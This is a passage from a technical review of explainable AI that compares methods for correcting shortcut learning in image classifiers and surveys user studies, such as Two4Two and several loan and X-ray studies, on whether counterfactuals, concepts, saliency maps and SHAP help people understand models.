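Deep Feature Reweighting (DFR) and Group DRO use no explanations. DFR retrains the network's last layer on equal numbers of images from each group. Group DRO retrains the whole network and gives more weight to groups with a high loss. Both need group labels, which record whether each image contains the shortcut.

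P-ClArC and RR-ClArC use the labels to compute a concept vector $v$ for the shortcut. P-ClArC then replaces each image's activations $a$ with

$$(I-vv^{\top})a+vv^{\top}\bar a,$$

where $\bar a$ is the average for images without the shortcut. If $v$ is the first coordinate and its average is 1, the activations (5, 2) become (1, 2), so later layers can no longer use the shortcut. RR-ClArC instead adds a penalty during retraining, the squared derivative of the output along $v$. This derivative is the sensitivity that Kim and colleagues used to measure a concept's importance.

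When a dataset has no group labels, attribution maps can be used to create them. SpRAy computes an attribution map for every image and clusters similar maps. A person then decides which clusters correspond to the shortcut. Other methods use the resulting labels to correct the shortcut.

Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation (CFKD) needs no group labels. It generates four counterfactuals for each image, and a teacher classifies them. CFKD then adds the counterfactuals whose true label is unchanged to the data and retrains the last layer. In practice the teacher would be an expert, but the experiments used a second classifier trained on data without the shortcut.

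The methods differ greatly in how much computation and labelling they need. DFR converged within a few epochs, and P-ClArC took a minute or two per run. Group DRO needed hundreds of epochs but never more than two hours. RR-ClArC sometimes took over 200 epochs, each up to twice as long as normal, and needed an extensive search for good settings. CFKD required the most computation. It also needs up to 4,000 judgements for 1,000 images, whereas group labels need one judgement per image. However, making CFKD's judgements requires only knowledge of the task, while assigning group labels requires knowing the shortcut.

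### True and false counterfactuals

Delzer and Bender call a counterfactual true if it changes the feature that should decide the class, such as the mouth, and false if it changes only something else, such as the watermark. Both kinds change the label the classifier assigns. The teacher tells them apart by judging whether the new image really belongs to the other class.

A false counterfactual can still be a correct explanation, and it may be excellent evidence that the classifier relies on a shortcut. It is also useful for retraining because it can add to a rare group, for example unsmiling faces with a more opaque watermark. CFKD discards true counterfactuals, which usually belong to groups that are already large. The share of true counterfactuals, called feedback accuracy, helps to decide when to stop retraining. Ordinary validation images are less useful for this because they contain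 the same shortcut.

The teacher judges the edited image without checking what caused the classifier's decision. If an edit adds both a smile and an opaque watermark, the teacher marks it as true even if the classifier responded only to the watermark. The teacher would mark an adversarial example as false because its true label hasn't changed, but the example wouldn't reveal a shortcut that anyone could name.

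### Accuracy on the worst group

The table shows accuracy on the worst group, in percent. All methods except CFKD had the correct group labels.

| Data | Uncorrected | DFR | Group DRO | P-ClArC | RR-ClArC | CFKD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares, two rare groups | 2 | 5 | 50 | 37 | 54 | 88 |
| Squares, one rare group | 12 | 50 | 59 | 63 | 81 | 78 |
| Smiling, two rare groups | 7 | 34 | 5 | 28 | 33 | 51 |
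| Smiling, one rare group | 1 | 2 | 43 | 14 | 65 | 84 |
| Blond, two rare groups | 38 | 36 | 39 | 39 | 56 | 52 |
| Blond, one rare group | 41 | 42 | 43 | 56 | 66 | 68 |
| Camelyon17, two rare groups | 9 | 23 | 54 | 63 | 69 | 46 |
| Camelyon17, one rare group | 42 | 61 | 76 | 65 | 55 | 36 |
| Follicles | 48 | 71 | 67 | 67 | 67 | 67 |

CFKD came first in four of the nine cases and RR-ClArC in three. Their averages were close, at 63% and 61%. P-ClArC averaged 48%, the same as Group DRO, which doesn't use an explanation, so using one was not always an advantage. CFKD had a clearer lead in average accuracy over the four groups, where it came first in six cases.

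DFR was at a disadvantage because it had to reuse 32 training images, which most of the classifiers already labelled perfectly. Its inventors recommend using data that the classifier hasn't seen. On Follicles, with 93 images per group, DFR had the best worst-group result, but the smallest group has only 117 images in total, so a few test images could have decided that ranking.

CFKD failed on the second version of Camelyon17, where accuracy on the worst group fell from 42% to 36%. Delzer and Bender couldn't determine why, because judging whether the edited tissue was realistic and correctly classified requires expert knowledge.

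### Labels from attribution maps

SpRAy produced usable labels for only five of the nine cases. The labels were almost perfect on Squares, but for the first version of Smiling, only 20% of the images that SpRAy placed in one rare group belonged there. With SpRAy's labels, average worst-group accuracy over the five cases fell from 58% to 48% for RR-ClArC, from 52% to 41% for P-ClArC, and only from 51% to 49% for Group DRO, which ended slightly ahead of RR-ClArC. CFKD, which doesn't use these labels, averaged 64%.

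SpRAy may have found real shortcuts in some of the cases counted as failures. It grouped Camelyon17 images by a black bar that appeared in only one class and Blond images by background colour, but the study had no labels to check whether either was a real shortcut. On the other hand, automatic clustering almost never worked, and the researchers knew the intended shortcut when they outlined clusters by hand instead. They doubt that someone without this knowledge could reproduce their labels.

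Chance also plays a large part in these results. On the first version of Squares, RR-ClArC's worst-group accuracy was 75% with SpRAy's labels and 54% with the correct labels, even though the two sets of labels were nearly identical. With only two validation images per rare group, the choice of settings depends partly on chance. The small difference between the averages of CFKD and RR-ClArC is therefore weak evidence that either method is better.

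### Faster counterfactuals from foundation models

SCE produces about 0.02 counterfactuals per second, so 4,000 take roughly two days on one processor. *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models* (Bender, Kunz and colleagues, 2026) presents DiDAE, which takes about a minute and a half to produce 4,000 on Squares. DiDAE uses a foundation model, a large network already trained on many images, to convert the picture into a vector. It then moves the vector along one direction from a dictionary, ideally a direction that represents a single property, and a diffusion model turns the new vector back into a picture.

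The faster method did not remove more errors on every dataset. On Squares, retraining with DiDAE removed 77% of the errors, while retraining with SCE removed 91%. DiDAE removed more than SCE on Blond (36% against 23%) and Camelyon17 (35% against 22%). However, DiDAE's results on Camelyon17 varied by 10 points between runs, and SCE's results on Blond and Camelyon17 each come from a single run.

DiDAE can also reduce the teacher's work. All edits along one direction should have the same meaning, so the teacher can judge each direction once instead of judging every image. On Squares, this worked as well as judging every image, but on Blond it lowered the gain from 33% to 21%.

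The researchers also used DiDAE to look for shortcuts in a classifier trained on ordinary photographs to distinguish freight cars from passenger cars. They ranked dictionary directions by how many edits changed the classifier's label, and found one related to railway tracks. The edited images showed that this direction represented a view down a receding track, often with no car, which the classifier labelled a freight car. Correcting the classifier raised average group accuracy from 96.4% to 97.2%. But it had misclassified only two of the 45 test cars with tracks before the correction, so this improvement is based on very few images.

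### Whether a successful repair validates the explanation

A program that pasted watermarks of random opacity onto the smile photographs and kept the correct labels would probably repair the classifier well, without examining the classifier or explaining anything. So CFKD's success could come from the additional images, the teacher's knowledge or the explanation.

*Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples* (Bender, Delzer et al., 2025) reports the most relevant controls. Adding diffusion-generated variants that weren't aimed at the classifier's weaknesses raised average group accuracy on Squares from 51% to only 55%, compared with 95% for CFKD. When the teacher judged at random, the classifier's accuracy fell to chance. These results show that generic extra images aren't enough and that bad feedback does harm. But no control had the same teacher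 label an equal number of edits chosen without reference to the classifier, so the results don't isolate how much the explanation contributed.

Changing only the generator comes closer. Under the same procedure, Squares accuracy was 51% with ACE or DiME, 88% with FastDiME and 95% with SCE. But generators also differ in how many usable images they produce, and results vary considerably between studies. The table compares the gain on Squares in three papers, with the middle column calculated from the published accuracies.

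| Generator | June 2025 | October 2025 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACE | 0% | 0% | 39% |
| DiME | 9% | 0% | 69% |
| FastDiME | −3% | 76% | 66% |
| SCE | 93% | 89% | 91% |

SCE is consistently good, but DiME's change from 0% to 69% suggests that gain depends heavily on the set-up. Gain can also fail to reflect differences between explanations. When the June 2025 study removed SCE's mechanism for producing different counterfactuals, diversity on Squares fell from 96% to 7%, but gain fell only from 93% to 90%. A user would learn less about the classifier from the less diverse set, even though the repair was almost as good.

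The 2026 work on foundation models also weakens the earlier evidence for SCE's quality. On faces, SCE often added masks and textures that changed several classifiers' labels without making a meaningful edit. Such edits can produce high flip and carry-over rates. The researchers therefore give most weight to gain, but they acknowledge it is coarse and depends on the teacher.

Nearly all of this evidence comes from one group. Bender helped develop CFKD, SCE and DiDAE, and is an author of all four studies that evaluate them here. The reproducibility study is not an independent replication either. Its average group accuracies for CFKD, Group DRO and P-ClArC on five datasets are identical to those in the October 2025 paper, which Delzer also co-wrote, but DFR's results changed by up to nine points in either direction.

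One way to test an explanation before any retraining is to plant a shortcut and check whether the explanation finds it. The DiDAE study did this with a classifier of fireboats and lifeboats, selecting the training images so that a jet of water predicted the label. The water-jet direction ranked first in the dictionary, with 92 confirmed label changes. But the researchers had used that same direction to select the training images. The result confirms that the ranking works when the dictionary contains the shortcut, but a user looking for an unknown shortcut can't be sure that the dictionary contains it.

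## Two4Two, a test of whether people find a classifier's biases

A classifier can be repaired without anyone understanding it, and the repair experiments on images used a second classifier as the teacher instead of a person. Sixt, Schuessler and colleagues (2022) tested people's understanding of a classifier in *Do Users Benefit from Interpretable Vision?*. They trained a network on images with planted biases, explained it to each participant in one of three ways, and asked which properties of the images the network used.

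### Two animals and two biases

Two4Two is a program that draws two kinds of abstract animal, Peeky and Stretchy. Each has four blocks for its spine and four for its legs. One pair of legs always stays extended, while the other pair sits further in on a Peeky and further out on a Stretchy. The position of this other pair is a number from 0 to 1, up to 0.52 for Peekies and from 0.48 for Stretchies, so an animal with a value between 0.48 and 0.52 could be either, judging from its legs alone. The program also controls the animal's colour (red to blue), the shape of its blocks (cubes to spheres), its posture and the colour of the background.

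Sixt and colleagues linked colour and shape to the class in different ways. When the legs are ambiguous, Stretchies are more often red and Peekies more often blue, so colour helps the network tell them apart. This link fades as the legs become clearer. When the legs are clear, Peekies have mostly cubic blocks and Stretchies mostly round ones. Block shape is random when the legs are ambiguous, so it adds no information beyond what the legs already show. Background and posture have no link to the class.

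Invented animals have an advantage over photographs because nobody has prior beliefs about what makes an animal a Peeky. A participant who finds a bias must therefore have used the explanation to find it.

### Measuring what the network uses

A network may ignore a bias in its training data, so Sixt and colleagues measured each attribute's true importance by changing it alone and comparing the network's outputs before and after. An attribute's necessity is the share of cases in which the label flips. They also recorded the change in the logit, the score whose sign decides the label, and fitted a straight line that predicts this change from the change in the attribute. The last column of the table shows how much of the variation in the logit change the line explains.

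| Attribute | Labels flipped | Median change in logit | Explained by a line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legs | 41.7% | 2.49 | 93% |
| Colour | 7.1% | 0.89 | 75% |
| Shape | 3.9% | 0.58 | 31% |
| Bending | 3.6% | 0.61 | 0% |
| Rotation (yaw) | 3.5% | 0.67 | 0% |
| Background | 2.6% | 0.52 | 1% |

The study's correct answers were that legs, colour and shape are relevant and that background and posture are not. The evidence for legs and colour is strong, but changing the shape flips barely more labels than bending the animal does, and it changes the logit slightly less. The main difference is that shape's effect has a consistent direction. A participant who suspected that tilting an animal sometimes changes its label would have been right about the network but marked wrong.

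### Counterfactuals from an invertible network

The classifier is an invertible neural network, which means that its input can be recovered exactly from its internal features. The network $\varphi$ turns an image $x$ into features, and a linear classifier with weights $w$ turns these into the logit $f(x)=w^{\top}\varphi(x)+b$. To make a counterfactual, one moves the features along $w$ and runs the network backwards:

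$$\tilde{x}=\varphi^{-1}\big(\varphi(x)+\alpha w\big),\qquad f(\tilde{x})-f(x)=\alpha\,w^{\top}w.$$

Suppose there are only two features, $w$ is (2, 1), $b$ is 0 and an image has the features (−1, 0). Its logit is −2. With $\alpha=0.8$, the features become (0.6, 0.8) and the logit becomes +2, a change of 0.8 × 5 = 4. The step size determines the new logit, so no search is necessary.

The method also needs no second model to make the images realistic, unlike REVISE, whose autoencoder can hide what the classifier has learned. But it works only for classifiers built to be invertible. The classifier tested here had 261 million parameters and was trained both to model the images and to classify them. It labelled 96.7% of test images correctly.

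### The three groups

One group saw counterfactuals in a grid of ten rows and five columns. Each row showed one animal changing step by step, from an image classified as Peeky with very high confidence to one classified as Stretchy with very high confidence.

The baseline group saw a grid of the same size with 50 ordinary images, sorted by logit into columns from "very certain Peeky" through "unsure" to "very certain Stretchy". Anyone with access to a classifier could make such a grid from its outputs alone, so comparing an explanation method with this baseline shows whether the method is worth using at all.

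The third group saw example images of concepts that an algorithm had discovered in the network's activations, with the relevant regions highlighted. These concepts had no names, unlike the properties Kim and colleagues had started from, such as stripes. Sixt and colleagues kept the five concepts that correlated best with the logit, but their correlations were only 0.21 to 0.34.

Before collecting data, the researchers registered their predictions that participants would do better with counterfactuals, and worse with concepts, than with the baseline. They recruited 240 people with academic degrees, 80 for each group. Participants watched three tutorial videos, and the researchers replaced anyone who failed a comprehension test twice. Each participant then judged five attributes as relevant or irrelevant and justified their answers in writing.

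Two annotators read the justifications and excluded 48 people who had copied their answers or seriously misunderstood the task, which left 192. They excluded 18 people from the counterfactual group, 21 from the concept group and 9 from the baseline group. Some of these people may have misunderstood because the explanation was confusing. If so, removing them makes counterfactuals and concepts look easier to use than they are.

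### A tie overall, with differences by attribute

The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

| Group | Overall | Legs | Colour | Shape | Background | Posture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactuals | 84.5 | 100.0 | 82.3 | 90.3 | 79.0 | 71.0 |
| Sorted grid | 80.8 | 85.9 | 59.2 | 93.0 | 95.8 | 70.4 |
| Concepts | 32.2 | 45.8 | 32.2 | 32.2 | 18.6 | 32.2 |

The difference between counterfactuals and the grid was not statistically significant (P = 0.441), so the first prediction failed. In an earlier study with 43 retained participants, people shown the same kind of grid had scored 73.4%. The scores of the two groups shown this kind of grid therefore differed by twice as much as those of the counterfactual and baseline groups.

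The concept group did much worse than the baseline group, as predicted, and also worse than chance. Answering "relevant" every time would have scored 60%. About 81% of the group called the background relevant. Many participants expected a relevant feature to be highlighted completely and consistently, and some pointed out that a highlighted animal could refer to its colour, shape or rotation. This is strong evidence against these particular concepts, but they correlated only weakly with the logit, so they may have been poor explanations from the start, and named concepts could do better.

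Counterfactuals helped people find the two most important attributes. The gain for colour is more interesting because the grid has consistently failed to reveal colour biases to many people. Only 49% found the colour bias in the earlier study, and *Two4Two* (2021) reports 43% in a 30-person pilot with a different pair of biases. Judging by their written answers, many participants expected every image to fit a rule, so a single blue Stretchy convinced them that colour didn't matter. Most people who reasoned this way missed the colour bias. A row of counterfactuals avoids the problem because it shows how one animal's colour changes as the logit rises.

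Accuracy on the background fell from 95.8% with the grid to 79.0% with counterfactuals. To find out why, Sixt and colleagues trained another network to estimate the attributes in an image and applied it to the counterfactuals. On average along a row, the legs changed by 0.66, shape by 0.62, colour by 0.44 and the background by only 0.05, on scales of about 0 to 1. Even so, 21 participants noticed the background change. Of these, 12 concluded that the background was relevant, and the other nine thought the change was too slight to matter.

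In these measurements, shape changed more than colour, although colour flips almost twice as many labels. The size of a change in a counterfactual is therefore a poor guide to an attribute's importance. The participants' task could not expose this problem, because they only had to call each attribute relevant or irrelevant and did not have to rank them.

The researchers did not preregister the comparisons of single attributes, but they corrected for the number of tests. The result for legs remains clear after this correction (P < 0.001). The results for colour and background are weaker (both P = 0.033) and need repeating.

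### Saliency maps and X-rays

Sixt and colleagues didn't test saliency maps with any group, but they expected the maps to fail because colour and shape occupy the same pixels.

Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks*, tested saliency maps with a different task, asking 64 people to predict whether a network would detect a cat or a horse in each of 14 photographs. For each photograph, participants saw 12 similar images with the network's results, and half of the participants also saw saliency maps for those images. The maps raised accuracy from 55.1% to 60.7% (P = 0.045), which is less than one extra correct answer per person. In a similar prediction task described in *Sparks of Explainability* (2025), people who had trained with uninformative maps did worse than people who had seen no explanation.

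In *GANterfactual*, a study with 118 participants, counterfactuals helped people predict a classifier's diagnoses far better than heatmaps did. The classifier detected pneumonia in chest X-rays, and participants predicted its diagnosis for 12 images. One group used a slider that faded each X-ray into a counterfactual. For the other groups, the slider faded it into a heatmap from LIME or layer-wise relevance propagation. The counterfactual group's predictions were more accurate by about 1.5 standard deviations.

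However, the counterfactuals may have revealed the answers, because participants saw an explanation of the same prediction they had to guess. If the lungs become clearer as the slider moves, the counterfactual is a healthy version, so the classifier must have diagnosed pneumonia. The heatmaps showed which regions supported the diagnosis but not what the diagnosis was. The participants' descriptions of the classifier afterwards are better evidence of learning. The counterfactual group more often mentioned cloudiness in the lungs, the main sign the classifier had been trained to detect, while people with heatmaps often named organs or regions.

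### Keeping the answers out of the explanation

Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, designed two tests that avoid such giveaways. In forward simulation, participants study 16 examples with the model's predictions and then predict its output for new inputs. They study the same examples again with explanations and repeat the predictions. In counterfactual simulation, participants see an input and the model's prediction for it, and predict the model's output for an edited version. They do this first without an explanation of the original prediction and then with one. The model is wrong on half of the inputs, so knowing the true label doesn't help. Apart from practice effects, any average gain between the two rounds should come from the explanations.

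The participants were 32 students with some training in computer science or statistics. The models classified film reviews or predicted income from census data. Besides LIME, the study included Anchor, which finds a rule that almost guarantees the prediction, and a prototype method, which shows a similar known case. The decision-boundary method shows a counterfactual and the step-by-step edits that lead to it. A fifth method combined the other four. The table gives the change in accuracy in percentage points. The first two columns split the responses by type of data, and the last two split the same responses by type of test.

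| Method | Tables | Text | Forward | Counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | +11.3 | +1.0 | +5.7 | +5.3 |
| Anchor | +5.0 | +1.7 | +0.9 | +5.7 |
| Prototype | +1.7 | +3.7 | −2.6 | +9.5 |
| Decision boundary | +5.3 | −1.9 | −0.9 | +2.5 |
| Combination | +0.3 | +3.8 | −2.1 | +7.4 |

Only LIME's gain on tables and the prototype method's gain in counterfactual simulation were statistically significant. With 20 comparisons, about one would reach significance by chance even if no explanation helped. The margins of error, about 8 to 13 points, were too wide to show whether LIME is better than the decision-boundary method. The prototype method also replaces the classifier with one that compares inputs to stored cases, so it isn't a post-hoc explanation.

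One film review shows why a counterfactual may not help people predict the effect of a different edit. The model rated "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events" as positive. The decision-boundary method changed the prediction to negative by replacing "bittersweet" with "sappy", "form" with "link" and "rich" with "unique". Participants had to predict the result of replacing "bittersweet" with "teary", "rich" with "vibrant" and "human" with "devoid". The counterfactual shows one set of edits that changes the prediction, but a reader can't tell which of the three edits mattered or whether "teary" would have the same effect as "sappy".

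Later studies used these tests for language models' explanations of their own answers. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* treats them as a special case of faithfulness, in which a person or a language model makes the prediction. Language models are cheaper than participants, but *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) warns that they can bypass the explanation. If a model predicts well without using the explanation, its accuracy doesn't measure the explanation's quality.

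### Counterfactuals and SHAP side by side

Two recent studies gave SHAP scores to some participants and counterfactuals to others. *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (Cau and Spano, 2025) asked 288 people to accept or reject eight loan applications. One group had no help, and another saw a classifier's prediction, its confidence and its general accuracy. Each of four other groups also saw one type of explanation, which was either SHAP scores, three DiCE counterfactuals, an Anchor rule or three similar applicants. The classifier was wrong about three of the eight loans.

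No group was clearly more accurate than the one without help. Cau and Spano set a threshold of P = 0.01 because they planned several tests. Counterfactuals (P = 0.015) and SHAP (P = 0.035) produced gains of similar size, but neither met the threshold.

In an exploratory analysis, counterfactuals seemed to help in some cases. Cau and Spano suggest that they encouraged people to follow correct predictions. But if wrong predictions are the reference category, as seems likely, the coefficients suggest that counterfactuals mainly helped people reject wrong predictions, which is arguably more useful. On the log-odds scale, the gain in accuracy would be 0.87 when the classifier was wrong and only 0.87 − 0.84 = 0.03 when it was right. This result is based on three loans per person, so it only justifies another study.

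Röber, Goedhart and colleagues (2026), in *Improving understanding and trust in AI*, studied house-price prediction, a regression task, with 236 participants. They compared no explanation, SHAP, ordinary counterfactuals and interval counterfactuals, which give a range instead of a single value. An ordinary counterfactual might be that the model would value the house €50,000 lower if it had 100 square metres, and an interval version might give 95 to 105 square metres.

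When participants saw the model's prediction and had to estimate the true price, only the interval group did significantly better than the group without explanations. The estimated gains, on a standardised scale, were 0.16 for intervals, 0.12 for ordinary counterfactuals and 0.10 for SHAP. The differences between the three kinds of explanation were not significant, although Röber and colleagues conclude that intervals are clearly superior.

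Participants then had to predict the model's output for new houses, which tests their understanding of the model more directly. No explanation made a significant difference to how well they did this. Even so, the interval group later chose to rely on the model more often than the group without explanations, at least when participants could see all the details of the house.

### Satisfaction and understanding

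In *Features of Explainability*, Warren, Keane and Byrne (2022) measured the accuracy and opinions of 127 participants. An app used a known formula to decide whether a person was over the legal alcohol limit for driving. One group saw counterfactuals, for example that John would have been under the limit if he had drunk 3 units of alcohol instead of 4. Another saw causal explanations, such as "John is over the limit because he drank 4 units". The control group saw only the decision. Participants predicted 40 of the app's decisions, with feedback and any explanation shown after each answer, then predicted 40 new ones without either.

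| Group | Correct predictions | Satisfaction | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual | 63.6% | 27.8 | 26.2 |
| Causal | 61.4% | 22.8 | 20.2 |
| Control | 59.0% | 25.9 | 23.1 |

Counterfactuals improved accuracy over the control group (P = 0.003), but only by about two correct answers in 40. They were not significantly better than causal explanations (P = 0.245), even though the causal sentence names the same feature and leaves out the value that would change the decision. Participants were much more satisfied with counterfactuals than with causal explanations, and counterfactuals also led them to trust the app more. Counterfactuals did not differ significantly from the control in satisfaction or trust, so the gap comes partly from a dislike of the causal sentences. Participants could already see that John drank 4 units, so these sentences may have seemed uninformative.

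Opinions also poorly predicted understanding in other studies. Hase and Bansal asked participants to rate how well each explanation showed the model's reasons, and found no evidence that higher ratings went with more accurate predictions. In the X-ray study, people given LIME heatmaps trusted the classifier about as much as people given counterfactuals, but predicted its output far less accurately. Cau and Spano's participants rated counterfactuals harder to understand than SHAP scores, but the two groups made about equally accurate loan decisions.
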